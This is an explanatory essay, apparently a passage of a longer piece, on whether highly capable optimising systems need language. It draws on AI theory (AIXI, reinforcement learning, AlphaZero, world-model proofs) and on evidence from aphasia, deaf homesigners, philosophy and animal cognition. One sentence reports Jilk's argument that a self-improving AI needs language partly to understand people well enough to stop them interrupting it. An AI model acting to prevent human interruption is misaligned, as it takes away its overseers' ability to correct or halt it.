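# Do highly capable optimising systems need language and communication?

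## What exactly is being asked?

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether intelligence depends on language. Descartes took speech as the mark of a thinking being, and in 1950 Alan Turing proposed conversation as a test for machines. AI has made the question a practical one. The most capable AI systems of 2026 learn largely from text, answer in text and often work through problems in text first. Other programs, including the first to beat the best human players at Go, reached that level by learning only from games, without using language. The question is whether very capable systems need language or whether engineers just found it a convenient place to start.

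The question is whether a system that pursues a goal, including one that could rewrite itself, needs language, or whether it could reach that goal by acting on the world and responding to what happens. The answer depends a good deal on what "language" and "need" mean.

### Optimising systems

An optimising system is a system whose behaviour steers the world towards outcomes that rank high on some measure. A thirsty dog is one example. In the essay *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint points out that if he moves his sleeping dog a few inches, the dog still finds its water bowl when it wakes. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting arrangements towards a much smaller set of target arrangements, and keeps doing so when something knocks it off course. Billiard balls in motion don't meet this definition, because if one is shifted slightly,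 they will probably all come to rest somewhere else.

His simplest worked case is a short program that finds the square root of two. The program holds a guess, *x*, and scores its error as (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when the guess is right. The slope of that error is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and the program keeps moving the guess a small distance downhill:

*x* ← *x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

From a guess of 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses rise slowly towards 1.41421. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the guesses return to the same number. A starting guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two instead, and a guess of exactly zero never changes, so Flint slightly overstates the case when he writes that any starting number will do. His theory allows for these exceptions, since every such system has a boundary beyond which it stops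 recovering. Programmers call this procedure gradient descent and use it to train neural networks.

This definition is broad. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets it, and so does a growing tree, but a program that only labels faces in photographs does not. Stronger optimisers can absorb more disturbance. A barrier would stop the ball on its own, but if the system also included a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the robot could lift it over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose definition Flint compares with his own, instead defines optimisation by how high the result ranks in an agent's preferences and how unlikely it was to come about by itself. Neither definition is generally accepted. *Defining optimization*, a statement of open research problems in the theory of agents, says that people in the field mostly think they know an optimising system when they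 see one.

Environment-responsive optimisation is the special case in which a system improves its behaviour only by acting, observing the result and adjusting, without sending or receiving messages. For example, someone alone in a hotel shower with an unmarked tap turns it, feels the water and turns it back a little.

### Signals and language

Communication means producing a signal because of what another agent will take from it. A driver who flashes the headlights to let another car out is communicating, but a burglar who leaves footprints in the snow is not, however much the police learn from them. The signaller need not intend to communicate. *What is human language, when did it evolve* explains that alarm calls often evolve because they protect the caller's relatives. This can happen whether or not the caller knows what its listeners know.

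Vervet monkeys, the textbook example, give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Biologists describe such calls as "functionally referential", and *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls* gives the two conditions: animals reliably produce the call in response to a particular thing, and listeners respond as they would if they had perceived the thing themselves. Meerkats can tell from another meerkat's alarm call both the type of predator and how urgent the danger is. Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015), in *Vervets revisited*, could distinguish the three vervet predator calls well by their acoustic structure, but vervets also make similar sounds in aggressive encounters, so the link between call and predator is looser than the textbook account suggests.

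Language is a shared system of symbols that combine by rules to express an open-ended range of meanings. For example, a note on a fridge might read "the plumber is coming on Thursday unless it snows". It concerns an absent person, a day that has not arrived and a condition that may never hold, yet the reader understands it at once without having seen that sentence before. Vervet monkeys cannot build a sentence like this. *Language Evolution* stresses that their alarm calls come in small, innate inventories, and criticises the habit of treating such calls as something like first words.

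Stringing symbols together is not enough either. The longest recorded utterance of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee taught to sign, was sixteen signs long, but it repeated just five different signs to ask for an orange. Researchers still argue about whether some animals combine their calls by rule, but nobody has found an animal in the wild that can communicate anything like the range of things in the fridge note.

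### Three roles that come apart

People use language for at least three things, and a claim that intelligence needs language could be about any of them.

One way a system might need language is as a medium for thinking. Some philosophers since Wilhelm von Humboldt have held that there would be no thought without language. *Language may indeed influence thought* describes this view as still having champions in philosophy but few in psychology or the language sciences. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues defend nearly the opposite view, that language is for communicating and thought runs independently of it.

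Language is also a source of knowledge. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) observe that people can learn that water is wet without language, but usually learn its chemical composition by being told. They think vocabulary itself passes on discoveries. Very few people could invent words for exact numbers, yet children learn them easily with the rest of their language. Adults who lack such words struggle with exact quantities, even when everyone around them counts.

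And language is a channel to other agents, for asking, promising, warning, haggling and lying.

*Language as an Independent Information Layer* (2026) draws a similar distinction between language, thought and communication, on the ground that some species think and communicate without language. Machines show the distinction more clearly. Artificial agents given a cooperative task and a communication channel often develop their own signalling code, as *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) recounts. These agents need never have read any human text, and they select their next move by arithmetic inside a network. Their codes may also fall well short of language in the strict sense, since they fit one task. Conversely, a machine could read a whole library and never send a message to anyone.

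### How the machines learn

Two kinds of training come up constantly in this debate. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and is adjusted according to a numerical reward. Suppose the task is to drive a simulated car round a track. At each moment the program receives measurements, such as the car's speed and its distance from the edge, and a rule called a policy assigns a probability to each possible action. The program picks an action using these probabilities, and the simulator returns new measurements and a reward, perhaps +1 for every metre gained and −100 for a crash. The goal is a high total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted: *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ and so on, where *γ* is a number slightly below 1. The training procedure makes an action more probable if it led to a larger total than expected, and less probable if it led to a smaller one. The car swerves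 at random at first, but after enough attempts it can drive round the track. None of these steps requires words. A person had to write the reward rule, and no doubt used language to think about it, but the program receives only the numbers that the rule produces.

A large language model is a neural network, made up of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer recalculates these lists, which are called the network's hidden state, and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The network uses the final list to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in text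 written by people. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, as in the square-root program, but with billions of numbers instead of one.

A network can learn that "Good" often precedes "morning" by little more than counting, as Lupyan and colleagues remark, but predicting the next line of a legal argument or a physics derivation takes a lot more. They think a large enough network learns much about the world by getting good at such predictions. Developers then train the network further on examples of the tasks they want it to perform, and often use reinforcement learning as well.

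Anyone who knows the language can read a model's tokens, but the hidden state consists of numbers that no one can read directly. So even a language model does much of its computation in a form that is not language, although it may also write out its reasoning in tokens (its "chain of thought") and read that back before answering. Today's leading models use language in all three roles at once, so it is hard to tell from their success which roles mattered.

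### Two arguments on a forum

The disagreement was already sharp before language models were any good. In an online argument from about 2016, one participant proposed that intelligence is simply a general ability to optimise. On this definition evolution counts as intelligent, because it finds very good designs for many purposes. An opponent objected that a magic wand that turns whatever it touches into gold would be a superb optimiser but plainly have no intelligence. The reply was that the wand can only do one thing, and the definition required a general ability.

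The opponent then argued that most of what humans accomplish comes from language, citing how little is accomplished by people who never learn one. For the same reason, the opponent said, people would build AI by trying to get a machine to understand language. The defender of optimisation replied that a program that could solve arbitrary optimisation problems would be enormously powerful either way, so "who cares if it can't speak language?" The opponent agreed that it would be powerful but still would not call it "intelligent", since being useful does not make a thing intelligent.

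Part of that quarrel is only about a word, but another exchange, from around 2015, is more substantive. *Philosophical differences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that few people were concerned about the danger from advanced AI. A commenter replied that they weren't concerned either, because intelligence among humans "means to talk intelligently, to hold conversations about deep topics". The commenter agreed that mindless optimisers exist, such as genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions and were already planning routes for delivery trucks. But the commenter thought a goal such as human health was different, because a machine would first have to understand what people mean by health and why they want it, and it could only learn that from people. The commenter pictured humanity as a single brain, with individuals as its neurons, words passing between them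 and libraries for memory. An AI designing a nutritious meal would become one more neuron, and very few of its ideas would be its own.

These writers disagree about where the problem comes from, as well as about the word. The defender of optimisation imagines a machine that already has a well-defined problem to solve, while the LessWrong commenter is thinking of problems that exist only in human words until somebody works out what the words mean.

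### Four answers

People give four answers to the question of whether a highly capable system needs language, and the same person can answer differently for thinking, knowledge and dealing with others.

The defender of optimisation has the simplest answer, that language is unnecessary. On this view, a system is capable if it reliably brings about the outcomes it aims at, and whether it has words is a detail of how it works.

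Others hold that language is necessary, but they mean different things by that. The Humboldt tradition holds that thought is impossible without language. Jilk (2017) argues more narrowly, in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, that an AI system needs something like the human faculty for concepts and words to sustain an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems keep building more intelligent successors. Without this faculty, he argues, the system could not use what humans have written down and would have to rediscover much of it from scratch. It would also understand people too poorly to stop them from interrupting it. Jilk does not claim that every superintelligence must have this faculty, or that a machine needs it to operate in the world at all.

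A third group considers language useful but optional. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) treats it as a medium for expressing thought that should not be confused with thought itself, and *Language as an Independent Information Layer* calls it a tool that helps thought develop but is not its source. Lupyan and colleagues fall between this group and the previous one. They expect that AI systems without language could match the kinds of intelligence found in other animals, but would struggle with more distinctively human kinds, such as reasoning by analogy or working out what someone else believes.

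The last answer is that language is a hindrance, a slow and narrow code that a capable system would discard once it had something better. Few authors defend this outright. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* comes close by suggesting that artificial agents may solve joint problems best through some non-linguistic form of computation and signalling. That suggestion falls short of saying that a capable system would give up language altogether, because these agents signal only to each other and have nothing to read.

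## Can a system pursue goals with no language at all?

The best argument that a system can pursue goals without language starts from a very general description of goal pursuit. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then had to decide how an agent would learn its goal. People can be told, but Legg and Hutter thought language was "too strong an assumption" to make about agents in general, and pointed out that explaining things to a dog or a cat isn't very effective. They therefore used reward to convey the goal.

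### Actions, observations and rewards

One of their examples is a betting game. In each round a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins, worth a dollar together, if the guess is right. As with the simulated car, a policy picks each action from what has happened so far. Here the action is the guess, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is the dollar. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, a player who keeps count will switch to guessing two heads without being told that the coins are loaded, and will then be right 81 per cent of the time.

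Legg and Hutter describe reward as a communication channel "with the simplest possible semantics", which is partly right. A trainer who gives a dog a biscuit is sending it a very short message, but a bush that bears berries isn't sending one to the animals that eat them. An agent that gets its rewards from a trainer therefore receives some communication, although it doesn't need language.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

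To turn their definition into a number, Legg and Hutter score an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate, and add up the scores with weights:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ *V*

Here *π* is the agent's policy and *Υ* (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. The sum runs over all environments. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in a given environment, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has 1,024 times the weight of one with 20 bits.

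The weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. After 2, 4, 6, 8 most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

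Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, and repeats the best one nine times in ten, scores higher.

The highest possible score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines its next action as the first action of whichever policy *p* gives the largest value of

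Σ 2⁻ˡ *V*(*p*, *q*)

This sum runs over every program *q* that would have produced what the agent has observed so far, given its actions. The length of *q* in bits is *l*, and *V*(*p*, *q*) is the reward that policy *p* would collect from now until a chosen horizon if *q* were the real environment. AIXI takes the action, observes the result, discards every program that predicted something else, and recalculates.

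Neither formula has a term for language. AIXI's programs are not a language, because language is a shared system and AIXI does not share its programs with anyone, even though they are strings of symbols that combine by rules and can describe anything computable.

For AIXI, speaking to people in its environment is just one more action, which it would take only if that raised its expected reward. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a robot must either repair a broken machine or find an engineer and alert them. If the repair would work six times in ten and fetching the engineer would work eight times in ten, the robot should fetch the engineer, unless the engineer is on holiday, in which case it should attempt the repair.

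The example treats "alert the engineer" as a single action, which makes speaking look easier than it is. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences, and the mathematics doesn't help to find one that brings the engineer. The best agents could still use language even though the formula contains none, and AIXI would presumably become very good at talking in a world full of people.

### Optimisation in bits

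Yudkowsky's measure, from his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, is even simpler. It uses the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's preferences, as the one the agent achieved. The optimisation power in bits is the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction.

Suppose a panel has ten switches, and each of the 1,024 possible settings gives a different result. An agent that reaches the best setting has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, which scores 10 bits. Reaching one of the best two settings scores 9 bits, and reaching the worst scores 0. The score is the same whether the agent asked for advice or worked without communicating.

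Commenters on the essay objected that the measure also leaves out how many attempts the agent needed. A program that flips switches at random until it finds the best setting scores the same 10 bits as an electrician who reads the wiring and gets it right first time. Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. This matters here because language may be mainly a way of saving resources.

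### Eyes and board games

Natural selection has produced eyes several times without any representation of an eye to work from. Animals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and those that see slightly better leave slightly more offspring. In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger modelled how a flat patch of light-sensitive cells could turn into an eye with a lens through changes of 1 per cent at a time. Even with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they estimated this would take fewer than 400,000 generations.

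Natural selection seems to have no goals, only one that people read into it afterwards. The eye shows that a process without language can produce excellent designs, but showing that an agent without language can pursue an aim requires a different example.

AlphaZero is an example of a system that pursues a goal without language. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced it in 2017. It started with the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) and no human games. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search procedure used those estimates to look ahead. The program played itself, and after each batch of games the training procedure adjusted the network so that its estimates better matched the search's move choices and the games' results. For chess, this took nine hours and 44 million games, which were generated on 5,000 specialised chips.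 In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

Like AlphaZero, its 2019 successor MuZero read no text and sent no messages. MuZero also looked ahead without being given the rules, by learning to predict what mattered for its choices: the reward, the best next move and the eventual result. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games and learned 57 Atari video games, using 20 billion frames of play for each, which is more than ten years at normal speed.

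### Is reward enough?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and three other researchers propose in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. They suggest that an agent learning by trial and error in a rich enough environment could therefore acquire most or all of these abilities, including language. For example, an agent that understands a warning can avoid harm, and one that can say "fetch" to a dog can get things brought to it. On this view, an agent can become capable without first having language, but will learn it wherever it increases reward. A McGill University lecture on the paper, also called *Reward is Enough*, suggests that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title.

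Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to using a single number as the reward. They think that some aspects of intelligence require an agent to keep several objectives separate, and that an AI system trained on one number would be unsafe. Their objection doesn't affect the point about language, since an agent could pursue several rewards without language just as it could pursue one. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, disagrees more fundamentally. He argues that maximising reward does not explain knowledge, language or imitation at all, and compares the hypothesis to radical behaviourism, a school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour by its history of rewards and punishments.

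Glukhov has a point about explanation, since "it increased reward" fits any ability an agent turns out to have. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because defenders of the hypothesis can always reply that an agent never learned to talk because its environment was too poor or its training too short. But if Silver and colleagues are right, a capable agent that could gain by talking to people should be expected to learn how, which counts against the view that advanced AI will be silent.

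### A world model is not a language

A general agent may need an internal equivalent of language. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must have an internal picture of the world. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that an agent needs no internal picture because the world is its own best model and the agent can keep looking at it.

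An experimenter can extract a model of the environment from an agent's choices. Suppose that each push on a stiff door opens it with a probability *P* that the agent has learned but the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open on at most 30 of its next 100 pushes, or press a blue button and have it open on more than 30. A competent agent presses the button that goes with the likelier result. The experimenter repeats this with every number from 0 to 99 in place of 30, and the number at which the agent switches buttons is close to 100 times *P*. The same method works for every action in every situation, and the experimenter doesn't need to look inside the agent.

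The error in each recovered probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

where *n* is the number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence. The failure rate *δ* means that on every goal the agent succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. If *P* is 0.3 and *δ* is 0.1, an agent that can handle 100 sub-goals gives away *P* to within about 0.07, and one that can handle 10,000 to within about 0.007.

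The proof assumes a finite world that the agent can see completely and whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to partly hidden worlds and to agents that act partly at random. Richens and colleagues tested their method on trained agents in a small artificial world with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

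*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes a relative of AIXI that predicts how much reward each action will bring, without predicting what the environment will do. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because this agent pursues one reward, and the theorem is about agents that can take on many different goals.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes "world model" as a loose term. People apply it to anything from video generators to robot controllers. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of probabilities for what situation will come next, given the current situation and an action. Nobody else has to share these probabilities or be able to read them. MuZero's model, for example, consists of lists of numbers. A world model can also use words. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that predicts, in text, what a computer or phone will display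 after a given command or tap. So a general agent must have a world model, but that model doesn't have to be made of language.

### What it would cost

All this shows that a system can pursue goals without language, but leaves open how much computation that would take. AIXI is the extreme case. No computer can run it, because no program can work out the shortest description of arbitrary data. Hutter's cut-down version considers only policies up to *l* bits long that run for at most *t* steps, and needs about *t* × 2ˡ steps for each action. If *l* is 1,000 bits, roughly the length of a text message, 2ˡ has 302 digits. Even the ideal AIXI can go wrong if it starts with bad assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that begins almost certain that any departure from a fixed routine will end all reward forever, and so never finds out otherwise.

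Genewein, Franklin and colleagues write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and that progress comes from searching more cleverly. They also suggest that training a huge network to predict the text of the internet could be a practical way to approximate the part of AIXI that makes predictions. If so, one of the more promising ways to approximate AIXI, an agent defined without language, depends on an enormous amount of language.

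The game-playing programs had advantages that few real tasks offer. Chess has exact rules, a clear winner and a board that the program can reset as often as needed. If each game took an hour, 44 million games would take 5,000 years. MuZero learned without being given the rules, but it could still lose any number of games. Natural selection lacked these advantages and was slow as a result. In a species that breeds as slowly as humans do, 400,000 generations would take ten million years.

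Some problems can take a great many attempts for any agent that has only trial and error. Hutter describes one in which only one of a great many actions earns a reward, nothing identifies that action in advance, and a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. Guessing a random six-digit passcode is one example. Even AIXI might fail 999,999 times before it got in, unless somebody told it the code.

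## Do people and animals need language to think?

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that language reflects complex thought without producing it. They argue against crediting language with everything people can do that other animals can't, even though people are the only creatures known to have language.

Their main evidence is a double dissociation, meaning that either of two abilities can fail while the other survives. Some people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have an intellectual disability but a nearly typical grasp of words and sentence structure. More surprisingly, some people who have lost most of their language can still reason.

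### People who have lost language

Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage, usually from a stroke. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with severe aphasia. The men heard sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of that event and one in which the lion killed the man. They scored 49, 32 and 38 out of 100, where guessing would give about 50.

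Order matters in subtraction too, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers. On 40 problems of this kind, the same men scored 40, 35 and 37. They also rarely ignored brackets, making this sort of mistake only seven times between them in 192 problems. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. One of the men had been a university professor with advanced knowledge of mathematics, but he made the most errors in multiplication and division. Two of the three were unreliable with number words, so they probably weren't translating the sums into words in their heads.

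One of these men, known as S.A., was 78 when he took part in a study of logic (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*). He and another man with severe aphasia, G.S., had to work out the rule that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, if 5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7 and 6, 8 becomes 8, 6, 8, the rule is to copy the last number to the front. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. These results did not differ significantly from those of 40 people without aphasia. Both men also scored well above average for their age on a test in which they had to choose the picture that completes a pattern.

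MIT News' *What is language for?* adds that people with severe aphasia can still play chess, but gives no scores. The careful studies include very few patients, because such complete language loss is rare. But even one clear case is strong evidence, because if a kind of reasoning required working language, nobody without working language could do it.

### Brain scans

Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. Researchers first find each person's language network, a set of areas mostly on the left side of the brain, by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read meaningless strings such as "u blunker". They then measure the same areas during other tasks.

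Kean and colleagues scanned 29 adults, of whom 17 or 23 did each logic task. In one task, people read short arguments based on a rule, such as "if the block is large, it is not yellow." In the easy version, they were told that the block is large and judged whether it follows that it isn't yellow. In the harder version, they were told that the block is yellow and judged whether it follows that it isn't large. The two versions take about the same amount of reading. The language areas responded to both, but no more strongly to the harder one. In a task with rules about lists, these areas responded slightly more when people were searching for a rule than when they were applying a known one, but this difference was less than a quarter of the difference between their responses to sentences and to meaningless strings.

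Some earlier brain scans had shown activity in Broca's area, a region long associated with language, while people made simple inferences. A scan can't show whether that activity is necessary for the task. For *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* (2022), Coetzee, Johnson and colleagues therefore used magnetic pulses to briefly inhibit part of Broca's area in 15 adults. Afterwards the participants were worse at judging whether two sentences described the same people doing the same things to each other, but not significantly worse at judging whether two "if ... then" statements were logically equivalent. Inhibiting an area associated with logic seemed to have the opposite effect, but this was not statistically significant.

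### When words help

In larger groups of patients, aphasia and poor reasoning often go together. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, 2015) compared 37 stroke patients with aphasia and 23 without. When asked to put pictures in order to tell a story, the patients with aphasia earned 35 per cent of the points and the others 61 per cent. On a test that needs less reasoning, spotting what is missing from a drawing, they scored 49 and 69 per cent, a gap that was not statistically significant. Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports reasoning. But the two gaps are fairly similar in size, and the average brain injury was more than four times as large in the aphasia group. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but that may not fully correct for such a large difference.

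The results of a study of 104 stroke survivors are harder to explain by general brain damage. In *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025) found that people with more severe aphasia were worse at exact number tasks, such as sums. But the severity of their aphasia was not significantly related to how well they judged which of two clouds of dots had more dots.

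Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages neighbouring brain areas together, so two abilities can suffer even if neither depends on the other. This may well explain the correlations, but it could also be that language helps people think, even though some manage without it.

Lupyan and colleagues think language is more than a minor help to thought. They cite a study in which people with aphasia had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour, which requires attending to one property and ignoring the rest. In other experiments, healthy people learn a new category more easily if it has a name, or if its parts are easy to name. Hearing a word can even help them see an object that would otherwise be invisible. When a second task uses their language abilities, they become worse at learning rules and at attending to one property, much like people with aphasia.

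Kean and colleagues object that many of the blocking experiments prove little. A second task might interfere because it is hard, so researchers need to compare it with an equally hard task that uses no words. Another problem is that repeating syllables mostly occupies the brain areas for hearing and producing speech, which lie outside the language network. These objections don't apply to the experiments that add words, which seem to show that words can change how well people learn and perceive.

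### Growing up without language

S.A. had used language all his life when he fell ill at 45, so his arithmetic can't show whether he could have learned it without words. Lupyan and colleagues think that parts of language processing become specialised and separate as people gain experience, so separate areas on an adult's brain scan don't show that thinking developed independently of language. Someone who learned a route from written directions, for example, may later drive it without recalling them. Lupyan and colleagues give the example of language models, which probably use different internal mechanisms to make verbs agree with nouns and to diagnose patients, although both abilities came from training on language.

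People who grew up with little language are a better test. Many deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign, and some of these children spend years with almost no language. Lupyan and colleagues report that deaf children without a conventional sign language struggle with spatial reasoning and with understanding what other people believe. Researchers usually test the latter with a false belief. For example, Anna puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, somebody moves it to a cupboard, and the child has to say where Anna will look.

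Difficulty understanding false beliefs can last into adulthood. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated through gestures they had developed themselves. These "homesigners" are sociable, even with strangers. But people mostly find out what others think by being told, and a lifetime of watching others had not taught the homesigners to understand false beliefs. Adults who develop aphasia have no marked difficulty with this, which suggests to Lupyan and colleagues that language matters mainly while the ability is developing.

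Number follows a similar pattern. Monkeys, fish and horses can represent quantities up to about three, and homesigners also represent these accurately, as *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) recounts. People without counting words have trouble with larger quantities, including homesigners who handle money. The Mundurukú of the Amazon use their words for one and two exactly, but not their words for three and above, according to *The counting principle makes number words unique*. Speakers of Pirahã, another Amazonian language, do very badly at matching one quantity of objects with another.

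None of this evidence completely isolates the effect of language. A deaf child without language also misses much of what other children learn at home and at school, and the Pirahã differ from city dwellers in many ways besides vocabulary. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that lacking language does harm, because language is an important source of information. But they point out that people deprived of it can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and work out chains of cause and effect, even if some of these abilities come late. They also cite evidence that language and reasoning already use separate brain areas in young children.

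A woman known as Chelsea was deaf from birth and had no exposure to language until she received hearing aids at 32. Baldo and colleagues found that she did well on several tests of visual and spatial ability but poorly on Raven's Matrices, a pattern puzzle similar to the one on which S.A. and G.S. scored above average. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that people may need language to develop some kinds of reasoning and can later use them without it. Lupyan and colleagues hold that people think better with the concepts they have learned from words, though they do not claim that people think in words. Most of the evidence about adults with aphasia is compatible with their view.

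### Does language create thought?

In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull (2024) follows the linguist Noam Chomsky in holding that language exists primarily for thinking. He argues that people create a thought by putting it into language, whether or not they tell anyone. Fedorenko and colleagues note that only some people report an inner voice, but Watumull replies that language can structure thought unconsciously.

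He answers that the evidence from patients and scans shows only how people use language, not whether they have the underlying knowledge. Some people know their language perfectly well but cannot read, and nobody concludes that humans evolved a separate faculty for reading. Likewise, a patient might fail with sentences while the underlying system still does arithmetic. Varley and colleagues had considered something similar as one of two explanations for their results. Mathematics and grammar might share a mechanism for building structures, which patients can still use for numbers after they can no longer use it for words.

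That mechanism would not be language in the ordinary sense. Watumull uses the word for a general ability to combine symbols, which may be words, musical notes or numbers, so arithmetic needs language by definition. Kean and colleagues also suspect that logical reasoning uses combinations of symbols, but they distinguish this "language of thought" from English or any other natural language. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "language" means. Watumull also says that no psychological or neurobiological experiment could refute what people know by introspection about forming thoughts, which makes his theory very hard to test.

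Chomsky also cites ambiguity as evidence that language wasn't designed for communication, arguing that a system designed for that would have less of it. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that someone who thinks "I'll meet her at the bank" knows which kind of bank they mean, so ambiguity would serve no purpose in a language for private thought. Ambiguous words do help speakers, who can reuse short words and rely on context to make the meaning clear.

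### Davidson's argument about belief

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that a creature without language cannot have beliefs. In the later essay, a dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. It seems natural to say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson asks whether the dog believes the cat is in the oldest tree in sight. He thought that a belief about a tree requires many other beliefs about what trees are, and he found it hard to see how a dog's behaviour could show that it has them.

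Davidson's main argument starts from the claim that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief. He supports this with the example of surprise. A man who thinks there is a coin in his pocket, and finds none, is surprised because he notices that his belief was wrong. Davidson thought that any creature with beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise, and so must have the concept of a belief.

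Next, Davidson says that having the concept of a belief means understanding that a belief can be true or false, depending on how things really are. Finally, he says that a creature gets the idea of how things really are by communicating with another creature about a world they share, and that this communication requires language. He concludes that only creatures with language have beliefs. He admits that he doesn't know how to prove that communication is the only source of the idea of how things really are, but he can't think of another.

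The claim that belief requires the concept of belief has drawn the most criticism. The philosopher John Searle replied that a dog barking up a tree will stop and run next door if it sees the cat go there. The dog corrects its mistake by looking, without needing any thoughts about its own beliefs. Most three-year-olds fail false-belief tests, yet few people would say they have no beliefs.

The homesigners' failure on false-belief tests supports Davidson's view that people need language to acquire the concept of belief, at least if failing such a test shows that someone lacks the concept. But if people also need this concept to have beliefs, as Davidson claims, then these sociable adults who handle money would believe nothing, which is hard to accept. Davidson could answer that their gestures are already partly a language.

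Even if Davidson is right, his argument doesn't limit what a creature without language can do. He pointed out that people might explain the path of a heat-seeking missile by saying it wants to destroy an aeroplane. The missile has no beliefs in his sense, but it can still hit the aeroplane.

### Crows, jays and chimpanzees

In 2002 the biologists Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik described how a New Caledonian crow called Betty used a straight piece of wire to get food from a small bucket at the bottom of a vertical tube. In nine of ten trials she bent the wire into a hook and pulled the bucket up. Many people took this as a sign of insight. But in 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of the same species also bend their plant-stem tools, so Betty may have been adapting a natural habit rather than working out a new solution.

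Planning is a harder test, because the animal has to act on a need it doesn't yet have. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues kept western scrub-jays overnight in one of two rooms, and served breakfast in only one of the rooms. When they then gave the jays pine nuts to store in the evening, the birds hid about three times as many in the room without breakfast.

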